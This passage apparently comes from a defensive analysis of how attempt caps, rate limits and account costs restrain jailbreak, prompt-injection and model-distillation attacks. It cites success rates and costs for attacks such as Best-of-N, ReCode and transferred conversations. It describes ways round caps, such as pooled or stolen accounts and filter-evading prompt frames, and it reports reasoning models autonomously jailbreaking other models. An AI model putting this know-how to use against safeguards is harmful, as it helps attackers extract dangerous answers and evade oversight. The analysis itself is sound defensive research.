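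However, VentureBeat reported that when Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, attacked GPT-5.2, its success rate rose from 4.3 percent at baseline to 78.5 percent in multi-turn scenarios. A cap on conversation length might prevent much of that increase, depending on what caused it.

Extra turns help an attacker by building up a history that makes the next harmful step look natural and by providing more chances to try. A conversation cap removes the history but leaves the number of chances unchanged, because the attacker can open a new conversation. Comparing ten turns in one conversation with ten one-turn conversations would separate the two effects. The cap works if the history matters most, but if the number of chances matters more, the operator needs a counter that tracks the account across conversations. An attacker can also paste a summary of the lost history into a new conversation,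 although the summary may influence the model less than its own earlier replies would.

Conversation caps are harder to use with agents, because an agent's history grows as it works. A coding agent may read dozens of files before it changes a line. Shah and colleagues found in early experiments that OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request appeared within a long record of earlier steps. A cap would stop the agent before the record grew that long, but it would also stop honest work at the same point. The operator could instead have the agent replace old steps with a summary, which shortens the prompt and lets the task continue. But the summary may keep an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page or file the agent read.

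## How much an attacker gains from more attempts

A counter that tracks an account across conversations limits how many times an attacker can try. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the attacker's chance of success rises with more attempts.

In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability *s*, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If *s* is 1 percent, this chance is about 10 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and almost 100 percent after 1,000. A cap of ten attempts would therefore stop about 90 percent of attackers, while a cap of 1,000 would stop almost none.

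### Why some requests hold out

Models refuse some harmful requests much more reliably than others, which changes how the attacker's chance of success grows with more attempts. Suppose one request in ten has a 9.1 percent chance of success per attempt and the other nine have 0.1 percent, so the average is still 1 percent.

| Attempts per request | Success if all requests are equally hard | Success with one easy request in ten |
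|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67% |

Easy requests usually succeed within a few dozen attempts, which leaves the attacker with requests that almost always fail. Testing each request once can't distinguish these two cases, but a cap of 100 attempts would stop 37 percent of the attacks in the first and 81 percent in the second.

The best-known measurements come from an attack that resubmits a request with random changes until the model complies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and generated up to 10,000 versions of each by scrambling letters, randomly changing capitals and adding stray characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41 percent within 100 altered versions and 78 percent within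 10,000. If all requests had been equally hard, 41 percent at 100 attempts would have meant 99.5 percent at 1,000.

With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, randomly altered versions of the text succeeded on 56 percent of requests, 22 times the rate from resending the same text. An operator who blocked only exact repeats would therefore miss the stronger form of the attack.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law,

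−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*),

where ASR is the attack success rate after *N* attempts. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, which puts success at about 62 percent after 1,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left side, so an attacker keeps gaining but pays ten times as much for each step. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

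An attacker who combines two jailbreaks can need far fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues combined their method with many-shot prompts, the number of attempts needed to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74 percent of requests fell from 6,000 to 274. A length cap that ruled out the many-shot prompts would raise that number back towards 6,000, giving a velocity counter far more attempts to count.

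### What the hardest requests do to the curve

Three papers from 2026 explain the shape of such curves by how difficulty varies between requests, and they disagree about the hardest ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive *N* attempts then falls in proportion to *N*^(−*α*), where a low *α* means that many requests are close to unbreakable. Someone who has measured success at *n* attempts can predict it at *N*:

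ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

If attacks succeed on 60 percent of requests within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts 84 percent at 1,000 attempts and 94 percent at 10,000. Across the attacks and models tested, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *α* is specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so an operator can't reuse a value from someone else's test.

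Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that failures sometimes disappear much faster. In their account, the share of requests that survive *k* attempts is roughly

*Ck*^(−*ν*)*e*^(−*μk*).

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and only the slow, polynomial part remains. If even the safest request has a fixed chance of failing, *μ* is positive and the exponential part dominates. When that chance is 1 percent, *μ* is about 0.01, and the exponential factor is one in 22,000 after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern when they added adversarial strings to requests for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger GPT model kept the polynomial pattern under attack. A cap of several hundred attempts could therefore protect the stronger model but be nearly useless for the smaller one.

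*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both results. A test set is finite, so it always has a hardest request. Once only that request is left, failures fall exponentially, even if they don't for harmful requests in general, so the sudden speed-up may only reflect the size of the test. Biroli also finds that the exponent in the power law drifts upward as attempts increase, as it would if difficulty followed a log-normal distribution. A model fitted to at most 100 attempts per request predicted results at 10,000.

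Biroli's fitted values show how much the gain from more attempts depends on the spread of difficulty across requests. On Qwen2.5 7B, each attempt at a typical request has about a 1.2 percent chance of success, compared with about 0.04 percent for a request two standard deviations harder. A hundred attempts at the harder request would succeed at least once less than 4 percent of the time. On the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, where requests differ less in difficulty, the same number of attempts at a request two standard deviations harder than typical would succeed 79 percent of the time. Most of these experiments added noise inside the model, which a customer of a commercial API can't do, but the same pattern appeared with scrambled letters.

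An attacker can vary the prompt, ask for several answers to one version, or do both. Biroli finds that the most efficient attack sometimes takes several answers per version. If an API returns several answers to a single request, an operator should limit answers rather than requests, so that every attempt is counted.

### Attacks compared at the same budget

Other attacks use each attempt more effectively than random changes do, but researchers often test them with different numbers of attempts, so their success rates aren't comparable. *Fair ASR* reruns 11 known attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target. Its main measure, ASR@*B*, is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within *B* calls.

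The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. TAP and PAIR use a second model to improve a prompt after each refusal. ReNeLLM has a second model reword the request and then places it inside a scenario such as a programming task. The last column gives the success rate at ten calls calculated from the first column, assuming that all calls are independent and all requests are equally hard.

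| Attack | 1 call | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls | 10 calls, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40% | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| TAP | 16% | 45% | 60% | 72% | 83% |
| Best-of-N | 9% | 38% | 60% | 79% | 62% |
| PAIR | 1% | 37% | 43% | 54% | 8% |

Which attack works best depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. TAP beats Best-of-N at ten calls, ties with it at 30 and loses at 100. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that random changes started behind a trained attacker model on GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it at 15 attempts. An operator who tests defences with a single attempt per request will therefore worry about the wrong attack if real attackers get 100.

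PAIR is the only attack in the table that did better at ten calls than independence would predict. It learns from refusals, and its first attempt is very weak. Most of its gain came in the first ten calls, though, so lowering a cap from 100 calls to 30 would reduce a PAIR user's success only slightly. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes this levelling off with a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens, and a cap set on the flat part barely reduces the attacker's success.

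Fixed templates are an extreme case. CodeAttack hides a request in a piece of code and has eight versions. When the model is set to give the same answer to a repeated prompt, an attacker has nothing left to try after eight calls per request, so a cap of ten would not have interfered. Within those eight calls, the attack broke 91 percent of HarmBench requests on average across the five models.

Newer models did better against these older attacks, but the paper also introduces ReCode, which rewords a request once and adds random character changes and a code-like frame. Within 20 calls, ReCode succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50 percent for TAP, 31 percent for ReNeLLM and 7 percent for Best-of-N. Averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 19 percent of requests at the first call, 46 percent within five, 60 percent within ten and 70 percent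 within 20, so lowering a cap from 20 calls to ten would have prevented success on only one request in ten.

### Where a cap on attempts protects

*ContextualJailbreak* tests a more persistent attack, which invents a conversation leading up to the harmful request and repeatedly revises that conversation. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could finish, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The table gives the share of 50 requests that reached each level.

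| Target | Score 4 or more: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 | Score 5: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |

Under the looser standard, cutting the budget from 100 attempts to 10 reduces the success rate by more than half on the strongest model but barely changes it on the two weakest. Under the stricter standard, the cut lowers success on every model, including from 90 to 36 percent on Llama 3.1 70B. A cap may therefore do little to stop an expert from getting nearly complete instructions but still make it much harder for a novice to get a full guide.

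Better training makes the same cap more useful. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before replying. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent. If each run succeeds or fails independently, a cap of three runs would barely matter without the training, because the attacker would still have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. With the training, that chance would be 38 percent for three runs and about 96 percent for 20. The 20-run figure would be lower if some requests are much harder than others.

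### What each success costs

*Fair ASR* reports average target calls because a success rate at a fixed budget doesn't show how many calls the attacker needed. The average counts the calls up to the first success, or the full budget if the attack fails. Dividing it by the success rate gives the calls per success. ReCode averaged 7.19 calls per request on GPT-5 and succeeded on 85 percent of requests, or about 8.5 calls per success. Best-of-N with a budget of 100 took about 118 calls per success on GPT-4o, and ReNeLLM took about four.

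ASR@*B* gives each harmful request its own budget, but an operator's cap applies to the whole account, which an attacker may use for many requests. An account limited to 100 calls would get about 12 answers from GPT-5 with ReCode. It would get about 25 from GPT-4o with ReNeLLM, but on average fewer than one from the same model with Best-of-N. An attacker who can choose among several useful requests will do better by dropping those that keep failing.

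Flagged calls set an attacker back more than calls that pass unflagged. In the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service's own content filter blocked 40.4 percent of ReCode's 1,580 calls, or about 14 for each of its 46 successes. Without its code-like frame, the attack made 1,198 calls and had 57 successes. The filter blocked 15.1 percent of those calls, or about three per success. If ten blocked calls closed an account, the attacker would lose more than one account per success with the frame, but would get about three successes from each account without it. Dropping the frame therefore helped the attacker more than halving the threshold would help an operator.

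Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in computation instead of calls. Their risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken against the average number of operations spent per request, including the work of any attacking model and of the judge. Moving from the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to the one with 7 billion raised the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk from 20 to 400 trillion operations for GCG, but only from 8 to 23 trillion for ready-made templates. Average efficiency, the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute, was about 18 times as high for templates as for GCG on the larger model.

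These amounts of computation cost very little. At the processor speed and price assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations cost a third of a cent. *Fair ASR* objects to counting operations because outsiders can't calculate them for a closed commercial model, and because a single total hides how many calls the provider had a chance to notice. Calls are the better unit for judging a rate limit or a counter.

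Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine success and effort in one score. A failure scores zero. A success after *K* extra calls, out of a permitted *N*, scores

1 − 0.2(*K*/*N*)².

If an attack is allowed 20 extra calls, a success after ten of them scores 0.95 and a success after all 20 scores 0.8. The attack's overall score is the average over all requests. However, the discount never exceeds a fifth, and it depends on how much of its own budget the attack has used. A success halfway through GCG's 250 steps therefore scores the same as one halfway through PAIR's 20, although it took over 12 times as many steps. In the published results, PAIR's scores are exactly 80 percent of its success rates on all three models, so every success counted as having used the whole budget. Calls per success is easier to interpret and needs no arbitrary penalty.

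Hughes and colleagues report that making up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. If the $9 covers all 159 requests, each success cost about 11 cents.

### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

The same arithmetic applies to someone who plants instructions for other people's assistants to read. The single-attempt rates in the table come from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and the other two columns follow from the formula for independent attempts.

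| Model | 1 attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (projected) | 100 attempts (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | almost 100% |

The projections are probably too high for an average competitor, because some scenarios are harder than others, but they may be too low for a skilled one. The attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained beat the newer GPT-6-Luna in nearly half of test cases within ten attempts. A single-attempt success rate below 1 percent therefore does not guarantee safety if an attacker can try 100 times, and a cap of ten attempts may not be enough against an attacker who has practised.

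### Attacks that need few attempts on the target

In the attacks described so far, the attacker does all the searching on the target model. Three other kinds of attack avoid this, and a cap on attempts does little to limit them.

An attacker can reuse a jailbreak that somebody has already found. Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had succeeded once and found that they worked again about 20 percent of the time. Discovering such a prompt may take thousands of attempts, but anyone who copies it needs about five on average and has an 89 percent chance of success within ten. Each of these prompts works for only one request. A universal jailbreak lets attackers skip the search for every request it works on, so once one is circulating, a cap can limit only how many answers each account collects.

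Attackers can also prepare on one model and strike another. *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 conversations that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and query without limit, and sent them unchanged to commercial models. They produced answers scoring 4 or more this often:

| Target | Success without any adaptation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
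| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

Most of these conversations would have worked on GPT-5 even with a cap of one attempt. The results on the two Claude models show that transfer isn't automatic, and a cap would give those models real protection against an attacker who had to keep searching.

Success also depends on which model the attacker practises on. Conversations developed on gpt-oss-120B worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20B 72 percent of the time, but those developed on Qwen3 8B worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2 percent of the time. GCG strings transfer less well than conversations. Ehghaghi and colleagues succeeded on 15 percent of requests to Qwen3 8B with strings optimised on another model.

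Planting text is the third way around a cap, because every victim's session gives the attacker a new attempt. Suppose an instruction on a web page works 0.5 percent of the time and 10,000 people's assistants read it. If the result varies from session to session, about 50 assistants will obey. Each attempt occurs under a different user's account, and none occurs under the attacker's, so a counter would have to add up suspicious events by web page or sender instead of by user. The attacker could respond by spreading the text over many pages.

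### Cheaper queries and cheaper labour

As models improve, queries become cheaper and take an attacker less work to write. Cheaper queries weaken any defence that relies on fees. If the price fell to a tenth, the $9 that paid for 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o would pay for about 1,000. A lower price does not weaken a cap on the number of attempts, but cheaper computing helps an attacker who practises on downloaded models, where no cap applies.

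Defenders can also use more computation, but they may gain less from it than attackers do. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on examples of attacks, mostly for simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. When the defender doubled the computation used for this training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than twice as much computation as before. Larger models gained more from the training, so defenders might have the advantage once models are large enough, but no model in the study was large enough to show this.

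Attacks now take even less human labour, because models can write and carry them out themselves. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) one set of instructions each. Each model then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests, and planned its approach in notes the target couldn't see. No human helped during the conversations.

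The study's headline success rate of 97.14 percent is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew the most harmful possible answer in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each request could involve up to 360 messages spread over nine models, so the rate is not the chance that one conversation succeeds. Results for individual targets are more useful. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful answer on 90 percent of requests, GPT-4o on 61 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86 percent (two of 70).

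Still, using a model as the attacker saves a lot of labour. The main experiment had 2,520 conversations and about 25,000 attacking messages. At a minute per message, a person would have worked 420 hours, which costs $4,200 at $10 an hour. Reasoning ability seems to have mattered, since DeepSeek-V3, which lacks it, drew answers of the most harmful kind only four times in 900 when it played the attacker.

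Automated attackers have limits. Qwen3 235B often gave away its plan or lost track of its role as the attacker, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped on ethical grounds after succeeding. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, reports that more capable models attack better but that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The strongest models therefore have some protection from automated attack until attackers can use equally strong models.

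An attacker who has to write every message by hand may give up after ten refusals. Automation lets an attacker use the whole allowance under a cap every day, choose the requests most likely to succeed, and start again when the counter resets or a new account is ready.

### What caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would stop

The table shows the share of harmful requests an attacker would still break if each cap limited attempts at one request on one model. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ten and 1,000 attempts come from the fitted power law. "At least" marks caps beyond the largest budget tested, since extra attempts can't reduce success.

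| Attack | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search needing hundreds of thousands of queries to the target | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 41% | 62% |
| ContextualJailbreak on gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 90% | At least 90% |
| ReCode on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | At least 70% | At least 70% |
| Conversations prepared on gpt-oss-120B and sent to GPT-5 | At least 70% | At least 70% | At least 70% |
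| Instructions planted for other people's assistants | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |

A cap of 1,000 attempts stops only long searches such as AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers. A cap of 100 also limits attacks that rely on random variation, at least on models that resist well. A cap of 10 also interferes with attacks that learn from refusals, but the best recent method still succeeded on more than half of the requests within 10 attempts.

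In practice, a cap of ten has to count flagged attempts rather than all messages, because ordinary users send more than ten messages in an afternoon. If the operator flags 40 percent of attempts, an attacker can make about 25 before reaching the cap. That rises to about 67 if the operator flags 15 percent, and about 1,000 if it flags 1 percent.

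## What a replacement account costs and how soon it is lost

An attacker who reaches the cap on one account can continue from another, so a per-account limit constrains the attacker only if accounts are scarce. Their scarcity depends on how much a replacement costs and how much the attacker can use it before losing it.

### What a phone check adds to the price

Many online services text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Dealers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to strangers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one such verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

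| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A phone check can cost an attacker several dollars, but only if the service requires a number from such a country. If the service accepts British numbers, the check adds about ten cents to the cost of an account. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

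Prices also vary by platform. A verification costs an average of eight cents for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp. In the month before national elections, the WhatsApp price rose by an average of 15 percent, probably because influence campaigns increased demand. Dealers can evidently meet that demand for about 15 cents more per account.

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes bought from one large dealer worked 21 percent of the time and codes from another more than 90 percent. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 26-cent code costs $1.24 per working account from the first dealer and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

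A dealer can recover the cost of one SIM card many times over by using it for hundreds of platforms, so a phone number is evidence only that somebody once paid for a SIM card. Dwork and Naor designed their e-mail puzzles to prevent savings from this kind of reuse.

### Pooled, resold and stolen access

An account with a model provider may require a payment card and a network address in a permitted country as well as a phone code, so the resale price of model access gives a better idea of the total cost. Dekker (2026) found a seller in a Chinese-language Telegram channel who offered access to Anthropic's Claude at six cents on the dollar (*How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*). Some of this kind of access comes from free accounts for Kiro, an Amazon programming tool that runs on Claude. Each account has a small allowance, but resellers can pool many of them behind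 a single connection so that the buyer never encounters the individual limits.

If that seller delivers the real model and makes a profit, opening accounts and replacing lost ones costs it less than six cents per dollar of use at official prices. One advertisement doesn't establish a market price, and a dishonest seller could substitute a cheaper model. But a buyer at that price would have paid about $20 for the queries that cost AISI $330 in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers. The buyer also loses nothing when the provider closes an account, because the reseller has to replace it.

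Attackers can avoid even this cost by stealing an API key, the password that lets software use a customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took such keys from companies they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. At 1,000 requests a day, that would be about 21,000 requests at the victim's expense. The key's rightful owner had already passed any payment and identity checks.

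### Payment checks, identity checks and access tiers

Requiring a payment card gives the operator another way to link accounts, though it doesn't stop someone with stolen or virtual cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that connected one group of fraudulent accounts. An attacker must either find a separate card for each account or risk losing all of them together.

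Anthropic's systems can require identity verification when an account shows signs of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and users who fail to verify lose the account. Few honest customers therefore have to show a document, but an attacker can abandon the account when the request arrives and open another for the original price. A check at sign-up would require a new identity for every replacement account, but every honest customer would have to pass it too.

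Some access tiers apply stricter checks only where the danger is greater. Anthropic found that state-linked researchers had used resellers to get biological help from Claude. It then concluded, in September 2026, that the most advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. It had also seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. Restricted access may have prevented such attempts, though it also leaves few opportunities to make them.

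In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters were exploiting these routes most often. Later that year it introduced a protection for its models' reasoning that applies only to API accounts opened after 31 August. Exempting older accounts avoids breaking existing customers' software, but it gives attackers a reason to buy or steal those accounts.

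### Millions of requests through thousands of accounts

The largest published cases of account abuse involve distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies legitimately distill their own models. Unlike jailbreak attempts, most distillation requests would look harmless on their own. Distillation is a good test of per-account limits because it takes a great many requests.

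In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's capabilities without permission. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. If each account cost $1, the accounts would have added about 0.15 cents to the cost of each exchange.

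The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have carried more than 3,400 exchanges on average. Much of the access came through commercial resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

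The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. For four of these companies, the report gives enough detail to estimate how heavily each account was used.

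| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

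The last column assumes that all the exchanges in each row went through the accounts listed. Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day and Xiaomi's about 13. Many people send more than that by hand, so no daily limit that ordinary customers would accept could have stopped either campaign.

A limit on requests also doesn't explain why Alibaba needed thousands of accounts. Its traffic peaked at about 2,100 requests a minute, well below the 4,000 that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows a single organisation. (The comparison is rough, because Alibaba used earlier models and perhaps other kinds of account.) A spending cap would have mattered more. If each exchange cost five cents, three million a day would use up the full monthly allowance of 300 accounts every day, at $500 per account. Spreading traffic across accounts also makes each one less conspicuous and limits the damage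 when the operator closes one.

Banning many accounts at once didn't end the campaign either. Alibaba's first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If each account cost $1, Alibaba would have lost about $5,000 with the first pool. Even a much higher price might not have deterred it. If the two pools held 10,000 accounts at $100 each, the accounts would have added about two-thirds of a cent to the cost of each of the 151 million exchanges.

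Some companies didn't need to run the accounts themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' exchanges with American models. Users of such a service make ordinary requests for their own reasons, so a counter on their accounts would show nothing unusual.

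### Why nobody knows how much the bans prevented

These cases show that attackers replace accounts. Some also move to another model, as Zhipu did when Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable hampered it. But we can't tell how much copying would have happened without limits and bans, because no comparable campaign ran without them.

The growth between the two reports doesn't show how well the bans worked. The September figures for the five companies total about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total for three companies. The bans may have achieved little, or they may have slowed a practice that was spreading quickly. Anthropic may also have become better at finding it. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026), published in June, gave a figure less than a fifth of the one Anthropic published for Alibaba in September. Some of the difference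 must come from later traffic, but some may come from accounts that Anthropic had not yet connected to Alibaba.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also can't count exchanges it fails to recognise as distillation. It could learn more about the effect of bans by randomly assigning reseller networks to have their accounts closed at different speeds, then comparing how much each network collected afterwards.

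### What faster closure and stricter limits achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Their main target was Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic made the reasoning harder to extract, improved its detection of attempts to get it, and set stricter usage limits on accounts that kept trying. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reported that Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

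If each account in a campaign like Alibaba's were closed after two hours, it would send about 70 requests at a rate of 860 a day. Sustaining three million requests a day would then take about 42,000 new accounts daily, which would cost $42,000 a day at $1 per account.

The attacker could respond by sending requests faster from each account. At 4,000 requests a minute, one account could send 480,000 requests in two hours, and seven accounts a day would be enough. Fast closure therefore needs a low rate limit on each new account. A limit of 100 requests an hour would hold each account to 200 requests before closure, so the attacker would need 15,000 accounts a day.

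Anthropic introduced its measures at different times and hasn't separated their effects, so the stricter limits alone may not explain the reduction. The figures are Anthropic's own estimates. The company says that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get past all the measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain requests that its safeguards block, including some attempts to extract reasoning. This makes probing more expensive for attackers who pay their own bills, but not for those who use a stolen card or key.

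Making each answer less useful can also raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

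That advantage may not last through an attacker's later training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences look effective right after a model learns from the stolen answers but fail once the attacker trains it further by rewarding good results. After that further training, data that was easy to get from existing APIs improved the model as much as the full hidden reasoning did. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine many requests together could work better.

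### Query budgets as a defence

Few tests of distillation defences specify how many requests the attacker can make. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose describing every attacker by three things:

- *Q*, the query budget, is the total number of requests the attacker can send.
- *D*, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
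- *P*, the interface profile, covers what the service lets a user send and see.

Rate limits restrict *Q*, the attacker's request budget. An attacker can raise *Q* without needing new prompts by spreading requests over several accounts, paying for a higher tier or getting round the limit. If each account allows *q* requests and the attacker has *n* accounts, the budget is *nq*, so an attacker who can cheaply double *n* can offset a halving of *q*.

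Libon and colleagues tested how much this matters for antidistillation sampling, a defence that slightly alters a model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns less. At the settings they studied, its designers had reported that it could reduce the copy's accuracy by about 40 percent while lowering the original model's by about 20 percent. In that evaluation, the attacker could send each prompt only once. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 mathematics problems but let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong, and removed the repetitive passages the defence tends to produce.

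With twice as many requests as prompts, the copy almost fully recovered its accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings tested. At the February average of 670 requests per account, the original test would take eight accounts, and doubling the requests would take 16. An attacker could therefore largely defeat the defence at those settings by spending $8 on eight more accounts.

The operator may not be able to forbid repeated requests, because the defence makes the original model less accurate and honest users also have to ask again. Libon and colleagues calculated how many attempts an honest user would need on average and allowed the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, where honest users needed the most attempts, the attacker achieved a near-complete recovery within that limit.

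How well an attacker can copy a model on a given budget also depends on the interface. Libon and colleagues found that letting the attacker choose the first word of each answer added about five percentage points to the copy's accuracy at every budget they tried. Anthropic removed this option from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it. Operators should retest their limits when a service's features change.

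### Whether anyone notices the search

Distillers need a continuous supply of answers, but someone looking for a jailbreak may need only a few successes after a long search. It therefore matters whether the operator notices the failed attempts during that search.

Anthropic describes one such search, in which a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic recorded the search but didn't respond in time to stop it. If Anthropic had closed an account at every tenth rejection, the search would have used up at most about 1,200 accounts, which would cost $1,200 at $1 each. That is a small sum for an AI company, but the loss of 1,200 accounts in one search would have been hard for Anthropic to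 miss.

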